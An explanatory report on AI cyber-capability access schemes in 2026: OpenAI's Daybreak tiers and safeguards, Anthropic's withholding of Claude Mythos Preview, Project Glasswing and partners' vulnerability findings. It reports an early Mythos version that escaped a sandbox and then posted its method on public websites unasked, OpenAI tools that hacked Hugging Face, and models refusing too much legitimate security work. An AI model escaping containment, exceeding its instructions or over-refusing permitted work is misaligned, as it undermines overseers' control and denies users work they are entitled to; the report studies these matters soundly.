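In February 2026 OpenAI began relaxing its models' safeguards for people who proved their identity and wanted to do security work. The programme, Trusted Access for Cyber, started alongside GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model the company treated as High in cybersecurity. Ordinary customers could also use that model, but with full safeguards.

### What High means

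OpenAI first published its Preparedness Framework in December 2023. Under the 2025 version, a model is High in cybersecurity if it removes existing bottlenecks to scaling up cyberattacks, for example by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets or the discovery and exploitation of vulnerabilities that matter in real operations. OpenAI can treat a model as High as a precaution, without showing that it meets the definition. The company rated its models up to GPT-5.6 Sol no higher than High, so none reached Critical.

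OpenAI had some warning that its models were approaching this level. Its *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (2025) reported that GPT-5 scored 27% on capture-the-flag challenges in August 2025 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76% in November. In these challenges, a player breaks into a practice system to find hidden text. The challenges always have a solution and nobody defends the systems, so the scores are only a rough guide to what a model could do against a real company.

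A model rated High can have a general release only if its safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk of severe harm. With coding models, those safeguards also catch legitimate work, and OpenAI created the access programme largely to deal with this side effect.

### From a pilot to Daybreak

In the February pilot, individuals could verify their identity through an automated check, while a small number of organisations could get more permissive models by invitation. OpenAI warned that its new classifiers might affect legitimate developers and security professionals while it adjusted the classifiers. It still prohibited approved users from using the models to steal data, create malware or test systems without permission. OpenAI wanted to move quickly because it expected other developers to offer similarly capable models soon, including open-weight ones.

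GPT-5.4-Cyber followed on 14 April. OpenAI trained this version of GPT-5.4 further so that it refused less security work, and added the ability to analyse compiled software without its source code, which helps when an analyst has only a suspicious program. OpenAI at first limited access to vetted security vendors, organisations and researchers (*Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense*, 2026). It also gave the model to government testing institutes in the United States and Britain so they could evaluate its abilities and safeguards.

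On 7 May the company announced GPT-5.5-Cyber for defenders of critical infrastructure. It differed from GPT-5.5 mainly in being more permissive, and OpenAI did not expect it to do better on every test. There were now three levels of access, which OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) illustrated with the React flaw described earlier. GPT-5.5 with trusted access wrote the exploit, which the default model might refuse to write, and a vulnerable practice server to run it on, but declined to run it against a live website. GPT-5.5-Cyber built a tool for attacking live targets and tested it on a practice service.

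Nothing in that second request proved that the user owned the website. The model had to rely on the user's promise to attack only authorised systems and on OpenAI's earlier checks on the account. This is the main weakness of checking people instead of requests, and it becomes more serious as the model refuses fewer requests.

OpenAI introduced the name Daybreak in May, according to The Hacker News (2026), and on 10 August it split the programme into two tiers. Daybreak Blue gives approved defenders the general-purpose models with fewer blocks. Daybreak Red adds models trained specifically for security work, starting with GPT-5.6-Cyber.

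OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) compared how often each version responded to advanced requests, such as building a chain of exploits or bypassing a login.

| Model and access | Advanced requests completed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, standard safeguards | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Daybreak Blue | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 95.0% |

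Blue barely differs from standard access on this test because it removes only the separate systems that screen requests, and the model's training still makes it refuse. OpenAI wrote the test and filled it with the kind of request Red is meant for, so the results are a poor guide to how much Blue helps with code review or malware analysis.

OpenAI also trained GPT-5.6-Cyber to be better at some tasks, such as finding zero-days. It beat GPT-5.6 Sol at turning known flaws into exploits but scored lower on a test of finding and reporting vulnerabilities. OpenAI attributed the lower score to GPT-5.6-Cyber's shorter reports. The flaws the model found included two previously unknown ones in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. OpenAI reported them to Google, which issued a fix.

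The latest model in the programme is GPT-6 Cyber, which OpenAI announced on 5 November. *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm* (Shao, 2026) reported that researchers used it to find 81 unknown high-severity vulnerabilities in the Firefox browser. They also developed working exploits for 948 vulnerabilities in the Linux kernel, the core software of many servers, 588 of them previously unknown. OpenAI gave the model to a small group of Red customers first and planned to extend it to the rest over the following weeks.

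### The tiers in late 2026

The table lists the tiers as OpenAI described them at the end of November. Under Zero Data Retention, OpenAI does not store a customer's requests or the model's answers.

| Tier | Who qualifies | What OpenAI checks | What the model will do | What the user gives up or must accept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Any customer whose plan includes the model | No security vetting | Review code, model threats and write patches, with full safeguards | No extra conditions |
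| Daybreak Blue | Adults on an eligible paid plan; companies; governments | Identity or business details, intended use and risk | Refuse less on GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna and older general models, for work such as malware analysis and incident response | Internal use only; no Zero Data Retention by default; a hardware security key for individuals |
| Daybreak Red | Approved organisations; individuals cannot apply | A separate review of the organisation and its planned work | Refuse less on the newest general models too; offer GPT-5.6-Cyber for authorised attack testing and vulnerability research | The limits on use and retention that apply to Blue; compulsory single sign-on |
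| GPT-6 Cyber | Red organisations with separate approval for this model | The organisation's security set-up as well | Find and validate exploitable vulnerabilities | The Red conditions; by default, API requests only from approved network addresses |

An approved individual gets fewer refusals only on the less capable models. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra keep their standard safeguards under Blue, except that Blue users in a Red-approved organisation can use GPT-6 Astra with fewer refusals.

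Customers can also use Daybreak through Amazon Bedrock, a third-party platform that has offered both tiers since August, but they still need OpenAI's approval. In April, OpenAI warned that it might limit permissive models on third-party platforms because it could see less of who was using them and why. Ordinary approval does not let a company give its own customers access to Daybreak, but a separate partner programme does. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) named Accenture, IBM, CrowdStrike, Cisco and Palo Alto Networks among the firms that could build the models into security products and services.

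### How a person and a company apply

An individual applicant starts on a web page that lists any conditions their account does not yet meet. They need a paid plan and must switch on Advanced Account Security, which requires two secure ways of signing in. One must be a physical security key, a small device holding a secret code that nobody can copy off it. A passkey stored on a phone does not meet the security key requirement.

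The applicant can begin the identity check only after that. OpenAI turns down anyone under 18 and does not offer the programme in every region. It also considers the intended use, the risks and how much the applicant could strengthen security more widely. Daybreak is off by default, so approved users have to switch it on before making a request.

The system may offer another attempt to an applicant who fails verification, but OpenAI's support staff cannot overturn the result or explain the checks behind it. A technical fault in the verification process also led OpenAI to remove access from some individual Blue users it had already approved. They had to apply again, with no guarantee of getting access back. OpenAI apologised and called this its own error.

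The process is longer for companies. The owner of the company's workspace or API account applies for Blue within the product and asks an OpenAI account representative about Red. OpenAI may also request an intake form. The company's contact then gets an email from Persona, an identity-verification firm, asking for proof that the business is genuine. After its own review, OpenAI confirms which tier, models and users it has approved. Buying a contract does not guarantee approval.

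The company's administrators then switch on access for particular employees or software projects. OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding* advises them to begin with a narrow task, such as work on one code repository, and to name the person who will run it and the person who will review it. It suggests testing the access with the same React exploit, run only on the tester's own machine.

Some of these conditions protect against stolen accounts and against stolen API keys, which the French-speaking activist had relied on. A physical key makes it much harder to take over an individual's account. For companies using GPT-6 Cyber, an API key should work only from approved network addresses, so a thief would also have to break into the company's network to use it.

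### Demand and complaints

In April, OpenAI described an expansion to "thousands" of verified individuals and "hundreds" of teams. By early September, OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026) reported thousands of defenders in 2,000 approved organisations and workspaces. The two announcements show considerable growth, although they use different units. Neither gives the number of applicants or refusals, so they don't show what share of demand OpenAI was meeting.

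Government agencies as well as companies were clamouring for the latest tools, according to Axios' *OpenAI briefs feds and Five Eyes on new cyber product* (2026), which reported that OpenAI demonstrated GPT-5.4-Cyber to about 50 security practitioners from across the US federal government. A source familiar with the process said government applicants went through the same vetting as commercial customers.

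OpenAI also subsidised access, offering $10 million in API credits in February to teams with a record of finding and fixing flaws in open-source software and critical infrastructure. In September it committed $1 billion over about six months to subsidised access, training and support, with priority for organisations such as water utilities, local governments and community banks. Much of the cost to OpenAI is computing time on its own models. The sums show how much OpenAI was willing to provide, but they are weak evidence of demand until the recipients use them.

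The best-documented complaint is that models refused too many requests, even from approved users. Security researchers told OpenAI that GPT-5.5-Cyber, then the most permissive model in the programme, kept refusing their requests. In one of OpenAI's examples, GPT-5.5-Cyber refused to write a tool that decrypts browser cookies on a Mac, while GPT-5.6-Cyber agreed. Axios found high refusal rates across several companies' models. At the launch of GPT-5.6-Cyber, Jared Atkinson of the security firm SpecterOps said the model took less than a day to do work that its predecessors had failed to do over several weeks of on-and-off attempts. OpenAI chose that testimonial, and Atkinson credited better reasoning as well as fewer refusals.

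There is less evidence about slow approval. OpenAI promises no decision date and says the identity check may be quick while the rest of the review takes longer. A long wait could matter a great deal to a small organisation under attack.

### An invented example of screening

As an invented example, suppose 10,000 people apply and 100 of them mean harm. A check stops 90% of the harmful applicants and rejects 5% of the honest ones.

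| | Admitted | Refused | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful applicants | 10 | 90 | 100 |
| Honest applicants | 9,405 | 495 | 9,900 |
| Total | 9,415 | 585 | 10,000 |

About one admitted user in 940 means harm, but about 85% of the people refused are honest. If OpenAI tightened the check so that it stopped 95% of harmful applicants and rejected 10% of honest ones, it would keep out five more harmful people and refuse another 495 honest ones.

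The ten who get through are unlikely to be typical of the 100. They will tend to have convincing documents or real jobs in security, and they may be the more skilled attackers. The undergraduate hacker who had interned at a security company might have looked like a promising applicant. Ten such people using a model that rarely refuses could do more damage than 100 attackers using one with full safeguards.

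Monitoring after admission must therefore find ten people among 9,415 before they cause much harm. If it caught nine of them and wrongly flagged 1% of honest users, it would flag 103 people, of whom 94 would be honest. Automatic bans would be unfair at that rate, so someone has to review each case, looking at the user's behaviour over many conversations and asking for proof of authorisation where it is in doubt. The monitoring also has to detect when a thief takes over an honest user's account.

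Data retention matters in the programme because a company that cannot see past requests cannot easily spot an attack split into harmless-looking pieces. In April, OpenAI gave this lack of visibility as a reason to limit Zero Data Retention for its permissive models. Security firms have good reason to want Zero Data Retention, since their requests may contain clients' secrets or details of unfixed flaws. For GPT-6 Cyber, OpenAI generally requires API projects with Zero Data Retention to use an additional system, Private Safety Processing.

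Screening and monitoring users does not address the risk that a model will exceed an honest user's instructions. OpenAI acknowledged in August that reduced safeguards increased this risk. It was then still investigating how its own tools had hacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. It urged Daybreak customers to use a mode that reviews risky actions before the model takes them. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* describes the model of that name as trained to stay within the scope researchers set.

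### Wide or narrow access

OpenAI argued for wide access in April, the same month Anthropic offered Mythos Preview to a short list of organisations through Project Glasswing. It said that no company should "centrally decide who gets to defend themselves", and that clear criteria and automated identity checks could admit far more people than case-by-case selection. Small organisations need protection too, and attackers were already experimenting with existing models. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, criticised Anthropic's narrower list.

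Critics could reply that OpenAI soon restricted its own strongest tier. It released GPT-5.4-Cyber to a limited group on the day it published this argument, and about three weeks later it limited GPT-5.5-Cyber to defenders of critical infrastructure. OpenAI said openly that more permissive models needed tighter controls, but it was still deciding centrally who could have them. Its current criteria, which include an applicant's ability to strengthen the wider security "ecosystem", leave plenty of room for judgement.

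The reply is weaker against the rest of the programme. OpenAI had approved 2,000 organisations and workspaces by September, compared with roughly 50 organisations in Glasswing at its launch, and it let individuals apply. Anthropic was withholding a much more capable model that spring, whereas GPT-5.5-Cyber was about as capable as a model that OpenAI already sold to the public. OpenAI's wide list was easier to defend because the people on it mainly gained fewer refusals.

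GPT-6 Cyber does better than GPT-6 Astra on most security tasks, so OpenAI was also restricting access to greater ability. This model, too, went first to a small group. The widely available tier is still Blue, which may spare defenders many needless blocks in everyday work. But anyone who needs a working exploit for a live test will probably need Red, and self-employed researchers cannot apply for it.

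## Anthropic's decision to withhold Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model that it did not plan to sell to the public. The model was well ahead of Claude Opus 4.6 at programming, reasoning and research. Anthropic withheld it largely because it was skilled at finding software flaws and turning them into attacks. About 50 organisations received access through Project Glasswing.

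### From training to the announcement

Early signs during training suggested that the model would be unusually capable. Anthropic had previously let its staff use a new model as soon as its training checks looked satisfactory. This time it kept the first usable version out of Claude Code and similar internal tools for 24 hours while specialists ran about a dozen quick assessments. These included replaying a week of real requests from the company's programmers and testing whether the model would help steal its own weights. The specialists found no evidence that it was pursuing coherent goals of its own, and staff began using it widely on 24 February.

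The review missed the most worrying behaviour. Anthropic later concluded that the short deadline had encouraged testers to look for blatant failures, and that they had not tested long tasks enough. In one later test, an early version was told to escape from a sandbox (an isolated computer environment) and send a message to the researcher in charge. It succeeded, then posted details of its method on several obscure public websites without being asked. Anthropic saw nothing as severe from the final version, but still urged partners not to use the model where reckless actions could cause damage that was hard to reverse.

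Anthropic decided to limit the release after its tests showed that the model could find and exploit zero-days by itself. Its account doesn't date the decision, which could have been made at any time between 24 February and 7 April. A draft blog post that leaked before the launch through a misconfigured publishing system already warned of models that could outpace defenders, according to Platformer's *Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled*.

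### The tests behind the decision

The largest gap between Mythos Preview and earlier models was in building exploits. Opus 4.6 had found a set of flaws in version 147 of the Firefox browser but turned them into working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) reported in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* that Mythos Preview produced 181 working exploits in the same experiment and got partway to control in 29 more attempts.

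That test was easier than attacking a real browser because Anthropic ran it on Firefox's JavaScript engine without the sandbox and other defences that normally surround it. Almost every success relied on the same two flaws, but Mythos Preview still did better than the older models when Anthropic removed those flaws. In separate work, it combined four vulnerabilities into a browser attack that escaped the sandboxes.

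Carlini and colleagues also ran the models on about 7,000 entry points in open-source projects and graded the worst crash they could cause on a severity scale from 1 to 5. At level 5, the attacker takes full control of what the program does next. Opus 4.6 reached level 3 once and never went higher, while Mythos Preview reached level 5 on ten fully patched targets.

Two further findings suggest that the skill and money needed to find and exploit security flaws had fallen sharply. Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked the model to find a way to take over a machine remotely, left it running overnight, and had a complete exploit by morning, though engineers at an AI company are hardly typical amateurs. A thousand runs on OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, cost less than $20,000 and uncovered a 27-year-old flaw that let an attacker crash a machine over the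 network, along with several dozen other findings.

At first, outsiders could check little of this. Maintainers had fixed fewer than 1% of the flaws, so Anthropic could not responsibly publish the rest. It instead published cryptographic hashes, which let readers confirm later that Anthropic already held a given document in April. Anthropic partly extrapolated its figure of thousands of serious flaws. Contractors had reviewed 198 reports by hand and gave exactly the same severity rating as the model in 89% of them.

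Some independent evidence soon followed. Willison (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*, confirmed that the code surrounding the OpenBSD fix was about 27 years old. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, reports that the model completed 73% of the institute's expert-level hacking challenges. It was also the first model to finish a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, succeeding in three of ten attempts. It averaged 22 of the 32 steps, against 16 for Opus 4.6. The simulated network had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so the institute could not say whether the model would succeed against a well-defended company.

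### A decision outside the safety framework

Anthropic's safety framework had not required the company to withhold Mythos Preview, and the framework's thresholds help explain why. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect in a new version on 24 February, the day staff began using the model. It sets four thresholds:

- significant help with known chemical or biological weapons
- significant help with new and far more destructive ones
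- opportunities for an AI system to carry out serious sabotage
- the automation of research in important fields

None of them concerns hacking by the model's users. Anthropic clarified the policy's wording on 2 April without significantly changing its substance. Under this policy, the company judged that catastrophic risks from Mythos Preview remained low. The policy called for Anthropic to publish a discussion of how a much stronger model changed those risks, and *Anthropic did not publish a “risk discussion” of Mythos* argues that the company failed to do so.

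OpenAI's framework, by contrast, has a cybersecurity category. The AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) found it alarming that Anthropic's policy had missed the danger, especially since the company knew about Mythos when it issued the new version. Anthropic has a partial excuse, because much of its evidence about hacking came from testing after 24 February. But Mowshowitz had already objected to the omission when the policy appeared, and concluded that safety depended on trusting Anthropic to act sensibly whatever the policy required. Anthropic did act cautiously in April, but it withheld the model without being required to by any rule, so there were no set conditions for ending the restriction.

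Anthropic stated its criterion most clearly six weeks after the announcement, when Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* that the model's ability to develop exploits was one of the primary reasons for the limited release. They had worried most that it could turn vulnerabilities into the building blocks of an attack and then combine those into a complete one. Anthropic had also said at launch that it needed better safeguards before it could offer models of this class widely. Together these statements suggest that Anthropic's working rule was to withhold a model that can build complete attacks until safeguards can block its most dangerous outputs.

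Anthropic put no number on either half of that rule, and did not say how often a model would have to succeed or against what defences. Opus 4.6, which was on general sale, almost never built an exploit by itself, while Mythos Preview, which was not, did so routinely. The threshold could lie anywhere in the wide gap between them.

The standard for safeguards was also vague. On 28 May Anthropic reported "swift progress" on them and planned a wide release within weeks, according to Insurance Journal's *Anthropic Plans Wide Release of Mythos-Level AI Models in Weeks* (2026). On 2 June it wrote that sufficiently robust safeguards did not yet exist. On 9 June it publicly released Claude Fable 5, and its product head Dianne Na Penn told Fortune (2026) that the company now felt more confident in its guardrails. These statements may be compatible. Fable 5 passes many risky requests to a weaker model,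 and Anthropic could have been confident that this was safe while still lacking safeguards precise enough to let defenders through. Even so, outsiders could not have predicted the release date from Anthropic's published statements.

### Project Glasswing as an access scheme

The launch partners were the cloud providers Amazon Web Services, Google and Microsoft; the hardware makers Apple, Nvidia, Broadcom and Cisco; the security firms CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks; the bank JPMorganChase; and the Linux Foundation. They and the 40 or more other organisations in the scheme could use the model to look for flaws in their own code and open-source code, test compiled programs without the source code, secure employees' devices and run authorised practice attacks.

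Anthropic offered up to $100 million in usage credits and said participants would then pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens (a token is a short piece of text, often part of a word). The full credits would cover at least 5,000 searches at the cost of the OpenBSD search, or about 100 for each of the first 50 organisations. Anthropic also gave $4 million to open-source security groups. Partners were to share what they learned where they could, and Anthropic promised a public report within 90 days.

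Once admitted, partners faced few technical limits. Anthropic monitored their requests with classifiers that sorted possible misuse into three categories, but it did not use the results to block requests, so that trusted defenders could work freely.

| Category | Example | In Glasswing | Anthropic's plan for models on general release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Developing a computer worm, which spreads by itself | Monitored | Block |
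| High-risk dual use | Developing an exploit | Monitored | Block in many or most cases |
| Dual use | Detecting vulnerabilities | Monitored | No block announced |

Glasswing therefore relied heavily on choosing the right organisations and on those organisations controlling their staff and suppliers. Even approved users of OpenAI's access programme often met refusals at that time.

### How Anthropic chose the partners

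Anthropic described the first participants as "carefully vetted" without publishing the vetting criteria. Its announcement named the launch partners but not the 40 or more other organisations. Maintainers of open-source software could apply through an existing programme, but Anthropic gave no application route for other companies. Three of the launch partners, Amazon, Google and Microsoft, also sold access to the model through their cloud services. A great deal of the world's software runs on their systems, so there were security reasons to choose them, but outsiders cannot separate those reasons from the commercial ones.

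Government agencies soon wanted access too. In mid-April the White House and Anthropic were discussing possible terms, according to Axios' *Trump officials negotiating access to Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (2026). The Pentagon was in a legal dispute with the company at the time and had labelled it a supply chain risk. By the end of the month the National Security Agency was using the model.

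Anthropic then proposed to add about 70 organisations, and the White House objected. According to The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic’s plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies*, officials feared misuse and worried that serving about 120 organisations would leave too little computing capacity for the government's own use. Anthropic nominally controlled access, but the government, a powerful customer, was already trying to influence who else received it.

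On 2 June Anthropic announced a larger expansion, to about 150 new organisations in more than 15 countries. Many worked in fields that were barely represented in the first group, such as power, water, healthcare, communications and hardware. Each had to meet Anthropic's security requirements, which the announcement did not list, before getting access.

Anthropic did give a standard for selecting partners. It wrote that a successful attack on any partner's code could be catastrophic, and estimated that for most partners a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. The standard is based on the importance of the software rather than the size of the organisation, so a small volunteer project could qualify if enough other software depended on it. A single hospital or town council probably could not, although it might benefit indirectly when its suppliers fixed their products. Anthropic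 did not explain how it made the estimates or how it ranked candidates that met the standard.

Anthropic acknowledged that hundreds of thousands of organisations and researchers would probably need such tools. Glasswing had about 200 members by then. In October, Anthropic moved these members into the Specialized Access tier of its Cyber Verification Program, which has three tiers and takes applications from security professionals.

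### The unauthorised access in April

A small group outside the scheme gained access to Mythos Preview on the day Anthropic announced it. Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) first reported this two weeks later, on 21 April. The group met in a private online forum devoted to unreleased AI models. One member worked for an Anthropic contractor, and the group combined that person's access with an informed guess about where the model was hosted. The group showed Bloomberg screenshots and a live demonstration.

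The unauthorized users had used Claude Mythos Preview regularly, though not for cybersecurity, according to Reuters' *Anthropic’s Mythos model accessed by unauthorized users, Bloomberg News reports* (2026). Anthropic said it was investigating possible access through a vendor's environment. It had no evidence that the incident had affected its core systems or spread beyond that environment, according to The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model* (2026).

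*A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that David Lindner, chief information security officer at Contrast Security, thought a leak was almost inevitable. He estimated that thousands of people across the partner companies could probably use the model. If, hypothetically, 2,000 people had access and each had a one in 1,000 chance per year of sharing it or losing control of an account, the chance of at least one leak in a year would be about 86%. With 8,000 people, it would be more than 99.9%. Lindner also said that China must already have gained access, but his only evidence was how easily this group had done so.

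Vetting a partner company does little to prevent this kind of leak, because the weak point may be a supplier hired by the partner or the developer. Monitoring for dangerous requests might not help either, since this group was apparently not trying to hack anything and its requests may have looked harmless. Checks on who is connecting and from where, like those OpenAI later used for GPT-6 Cyber, would have been more useful.

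Anthropic hosted the model, so it could still cut off access once it had identified the users. The June requirement that new partners meet security standards addressed part of the problem. However, Anthropic did not connect the requirement with the April incident, and a partner's own security would not necessarily have protected an environment run by a different contractor.

### Danger, publicity or scarce capacity

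Anthropic said safety was its only motive for restricting Mythos Preview. Sceptics suspected that it wanted attention or lacked the computing capacity to serve everyone.

Later tests supported the claim of danger. ExploitBench, a benchmark built by academic researchers, uses 41 patched flaws in Chrome's V8 engine. Cheng and colleagues reported that Mythos Preview gained the ability to run any code it chose on 21 of them, while no other model did so on any in the same test set-up. Anthropic ran the Claude models itself, but the benchmark's creators checked the results. In ExploitGym, a broader set of 898 flaws, Mythos Preview succeeded on 157 tasks and Opus 4.6 on 15. Epoch AI, a research group that reviewed the public evidence, also found a major advance in exploit development, but was less sure of the practical gain in finding flaws. This doubt matters little to Anthropic's case, because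 its researchers were most worried about exploit development.

The suggestion that publicity was a motive came partly from a rival, Sam Altman, who called Anthropic's promotion of the model "fear-based marketing" about a week after OpenAI had launched its own security model. Willison, who had no such stake, agreed that calling a model too dangerous to release is a good way to create excitement about it, but thought the caution justified in this case. Maintainers of the Linux kernel and of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, had recently described a surge of good AI-written vulnerability reports. These reports came from other models, so they made Anthropic's claims more plausible without directly confirming them. Mowshowitz added that the partners could test the claims themselves and that exaggeration would quickly have backfired. Google and Microsoft had the expertise to notice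 it. Publicity may still have been a welcome side effect.

According to *Anthropic's Safety Superpower*, an article in the business newsletter Stratechery, cheaper open-source rivals, mainly in China, copy leading models soon after release by training on their answers. This gives any developer some further commercial reason to keep its best model from the public, whether or not the model is dangerous.

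The evidence that Anthropic was short of computing capacity is stronger than the evidence that the shortage drove its decision. White House officials believed that Anthropic had less capacity than its competitors and that its new supply deals would take time to help, according to The Decoder's *White House worried about compute limits as it blocks wider access*. Anthropic replied that "Compute is not a constraint" (Axios, *Washington has a new Anthropic problem*, 2026). Less than a week later, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told a developer conference that the company had planned for tenfold growth but had seen eightyfold growth at an annual rate, which had caused "difficulties with compute" (Enterprise DNA, 2026). Both statements can be true, because serving another 70 organisations takes far less capacity than serving every customer. Lee (2026), in *Anthropic's Capacity Pinch Cracks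 the Door for OpenAI*, noted that suspicions about capacity had grown as Anthropic's services became less reliable.

The terms of access and the test results fit the danger explanation better than a capacity shortage. A shortage would explain limits on usage, but not why Anthropic allowed only security work or gave away up to $100 million of usage, or why Fable 5 answered most requests itself and sent the risky ones to a weaker model. Fable 5 also reached the public only about six weeks after officials had described the shortage. Limited capacity may well have made an immediate general release difficult, and may have made the decision to withhold the model easier to accept.

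### The comparison with GPT-2

Commentators recalled GPT-2, which OpenAI had held back seven years earlier amid similar accusations of publicity-seeking. Mowshowitz argued that OpenAI was cautious in 2019 because it was generally uncertain what the model might do, whereas Anthropic was responding to a specific danger. The evidence supports that contrast. OpenAI feared large amounts of convincing fake text but found little sign of misuse, while Anthropic could name particular flaws, show the patches and let outside testers measure the model's ability to attack.

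The delays also served different purposes. OpenAI's four research partners studied GPT-2, and their work helped the company decide whether to publish the next version. Glasswing's partners used Mythos Preview to repair software that an attacker might target. Those repairs remain in place after the model is released, so a restricted period can make the eventual release safer. No similar fix could have made readers better at spotting fake articles during GPT-2's nine-month release.

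OpenAI and Anthropic both expected others to catch up. Several groups soon replicated GPT-2, and in June 2026 Anthropic predicted that many other companies would have models like Mythos Preview within 6 to 12 months, possibly without safeguards against misuse. OpenAI eventually published GPT-2's weights, while Anthropic kept Mythos Preview as a hosted model and instead offered the public a hosted model with safeguards.

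## What the partners with early access to Mythos Preview found

Anthropic published its first results from Project Glasswing on 22 May 2026, 45 days after the launch. They cover the partners' searches of their own software and Anthropic's separate scan of more than 1,000 open-source projects. Outsiders can check only the open-source work in any detail, because Anthropic keeps a public record of it.

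### The partners' own software

Anthropic reported that about 50 partners had together found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity vulnerabilities. Most had found hundreds each, and several said they were finding bugs more than ten times as fast as before. Elsewhere in the same update, Anthropic credited the 10,000 to itself and the partners jointly, so the total may include some flaws from its own scan. It did not say who rated the flaws' severity or how many the partners had confirmed.

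Anthropic also gave no breakdown by partner, because details of unfixed flaws would help attackers. By convention, the software industry publishes a flaw 90 days after its discovery, or about 45 days after a patch if the patch is ready before then.

Cloudflare, which runs a large network that delivers and protects websites, found 2,000 bugs in its most important systems, 400 of them of high or critical severity. Its team thought Mythos Preview raised fewer false alarms than human testers did. Palo Alto Networks' latest release had more than five times as many patches as usual. Patches are better evidence than findings, since engineers normally have to accept that a flaw is real before they fix it.

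Mozilla's results come closest to a before-and-after comparison. While testing Mythos Preview, Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox 150, more than ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with Opus 4.6. The two versions presumably shared most of their code, so Opus 4.6 had probably missed many existing flaws. But Anthropic did not say how much time or computing went into each search, and people may have run the second search better because of what they learned from the first. According to Epoch AI, Mozilla considered Mythos Preview as good as elite security researchers, though the model had not found any new kinds of vulnerability.

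### Would another model have found as much?

On 8 June, in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, the security writer Bruce Schneier (2026) called the common belief that Mythos was better than other models at finding vulnerabilities "just not true". A reader reasonably objected that Schneier could not know this without the data he accused Anthropic of withholding. The AI Security Institute had already found that Mythos outperformed earlier models in hacking challenges and simulated attacks, but these tests do not directly measure how well a model finds unknown flaws in real code.

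Epoch AI published a more careful review three days later, treating exploit development and finding flaws separately. For exploits, it combined about 15 benchmarks into one index and put Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 about three months ahead. Some people had concluded that the two models were equal based on results from an early version of Mythos Preview. The version that partners received in April was much stronger.

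Epoch AI found no benchmark that could still distinguish between the best models' ability to find flaws in source code. It therefore counted the serious vulnerabilities recorded for 21 notable organisations. The count exceeded the 2025 baseline by 142% in April and 262% in May. Spending on the search had also risen sharply, with up to $100 million in credits from Glasswing alone, and a company that searches much harder may find many more flaws without a better model. Epoch AI concluded that earlier models were already very good at finding flaws, and that Mythos Preview's advantage was probably that it raised fewer false alarms and better judged which flaws mattered, both of which would save human time.

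Glasswing had no comparison group, so it could not measure how much the model added. To do that, Anthropic would have needed to give similar teams different models and the same budget, then have reviewers judge the reports without knowing which model had written them. Instead, it chose partners because their software was important. Many are large companies with their own security teams, so a hospital or a small software firm might get less from the same model.

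Most of the evidence also comes from interested parties. Anthropic sells the model and chose which results to publish, and its partners had received free credits. Some partners sell security products and benefit from public concern about AI attacks. But companies do not usually like to advertise flaws in their own products, so they are less likely to have exaggerated.

The curl project gives a more independent view, because its lead maintainer, Daniel Stenberg, does not sell any of the tools tried on it. In May, a scan with Mythos Preview reported five vulnerabilities in curl as confirmed. The maintainers accepted one, of low severity. Stenberg (2026) pointed out that other AI tools, mainly from AISLE, Zeropath and OpenAI, had led to 200 to 300 bug fixes over the previous eight to ten months. Epoch AI took this as a sign that earlier tools had found everything in curl that Mythos Preview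 could have found.

But curl still had flaws. On 24 August, Stenberg wrote that Mythos and OpenAI's Codex Security could find nothing more. In *AISLE Discovered Six curl CVEs After OpenAI and Anthropic Found Zero*, an article on AISLE's website, Fort (2026) reported that AISLE then ran its own system and had submitted 29 reports by the next day, six of which became published vulnerabilities. In *A curl audit by Aisle*, Stenberg (2026) confirmed that by October the company had found 35 published vulnerabilities in curl, more than any other group or person.

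AISLE's engineers had worked on curl for about a year, and skilled people supported the company's software. The comparison was therefore between whole systems, and it suggests that the tools and people around a model can matter as much as the model. But it covers only curl, which is small and exceptionally well audited. Mozilla's result suggests the opposite conclusion, and Firefox is much larger, with more code that could contain flaws.

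### The open-source scan, step by step

The most detailed figures in the May update come from Anthropic's own scan, in which Mythos Preview flagged 23,019 possible vulnerabilities of all severities. The table tracks the more serious ones.

| Step | Flaws | Who made the judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Rated high or critical | 6,202 | Mythos Preview |
| Checked | 1,752 | One of six outside security firms or, in a few cases, Anthropic |
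| Found to be real | 1,587 (90.6% of those checked) | The same reviewers |
| Confirmed as high or critical | 1,094 (62.4% of those checked) | The same reviewers |
| Reported to maintainers as high or critical | 530 | Reviewers or maintainers where they had given a rating, otherwise Claude |
| Patched | 75 | Maintainers wrote the patches; Anthropic counted them, partly by having Claude search for them |

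One of the flaws was in wolfSSL, a library that billions of devices use to encrypt their connections. Mythos Preview built an exploit that let an attacker forge the digital certificates that prove a website's identity. A criminal could have used it to run a fake bank site that looked legitimate. The maintainers have since fixed the flaw.
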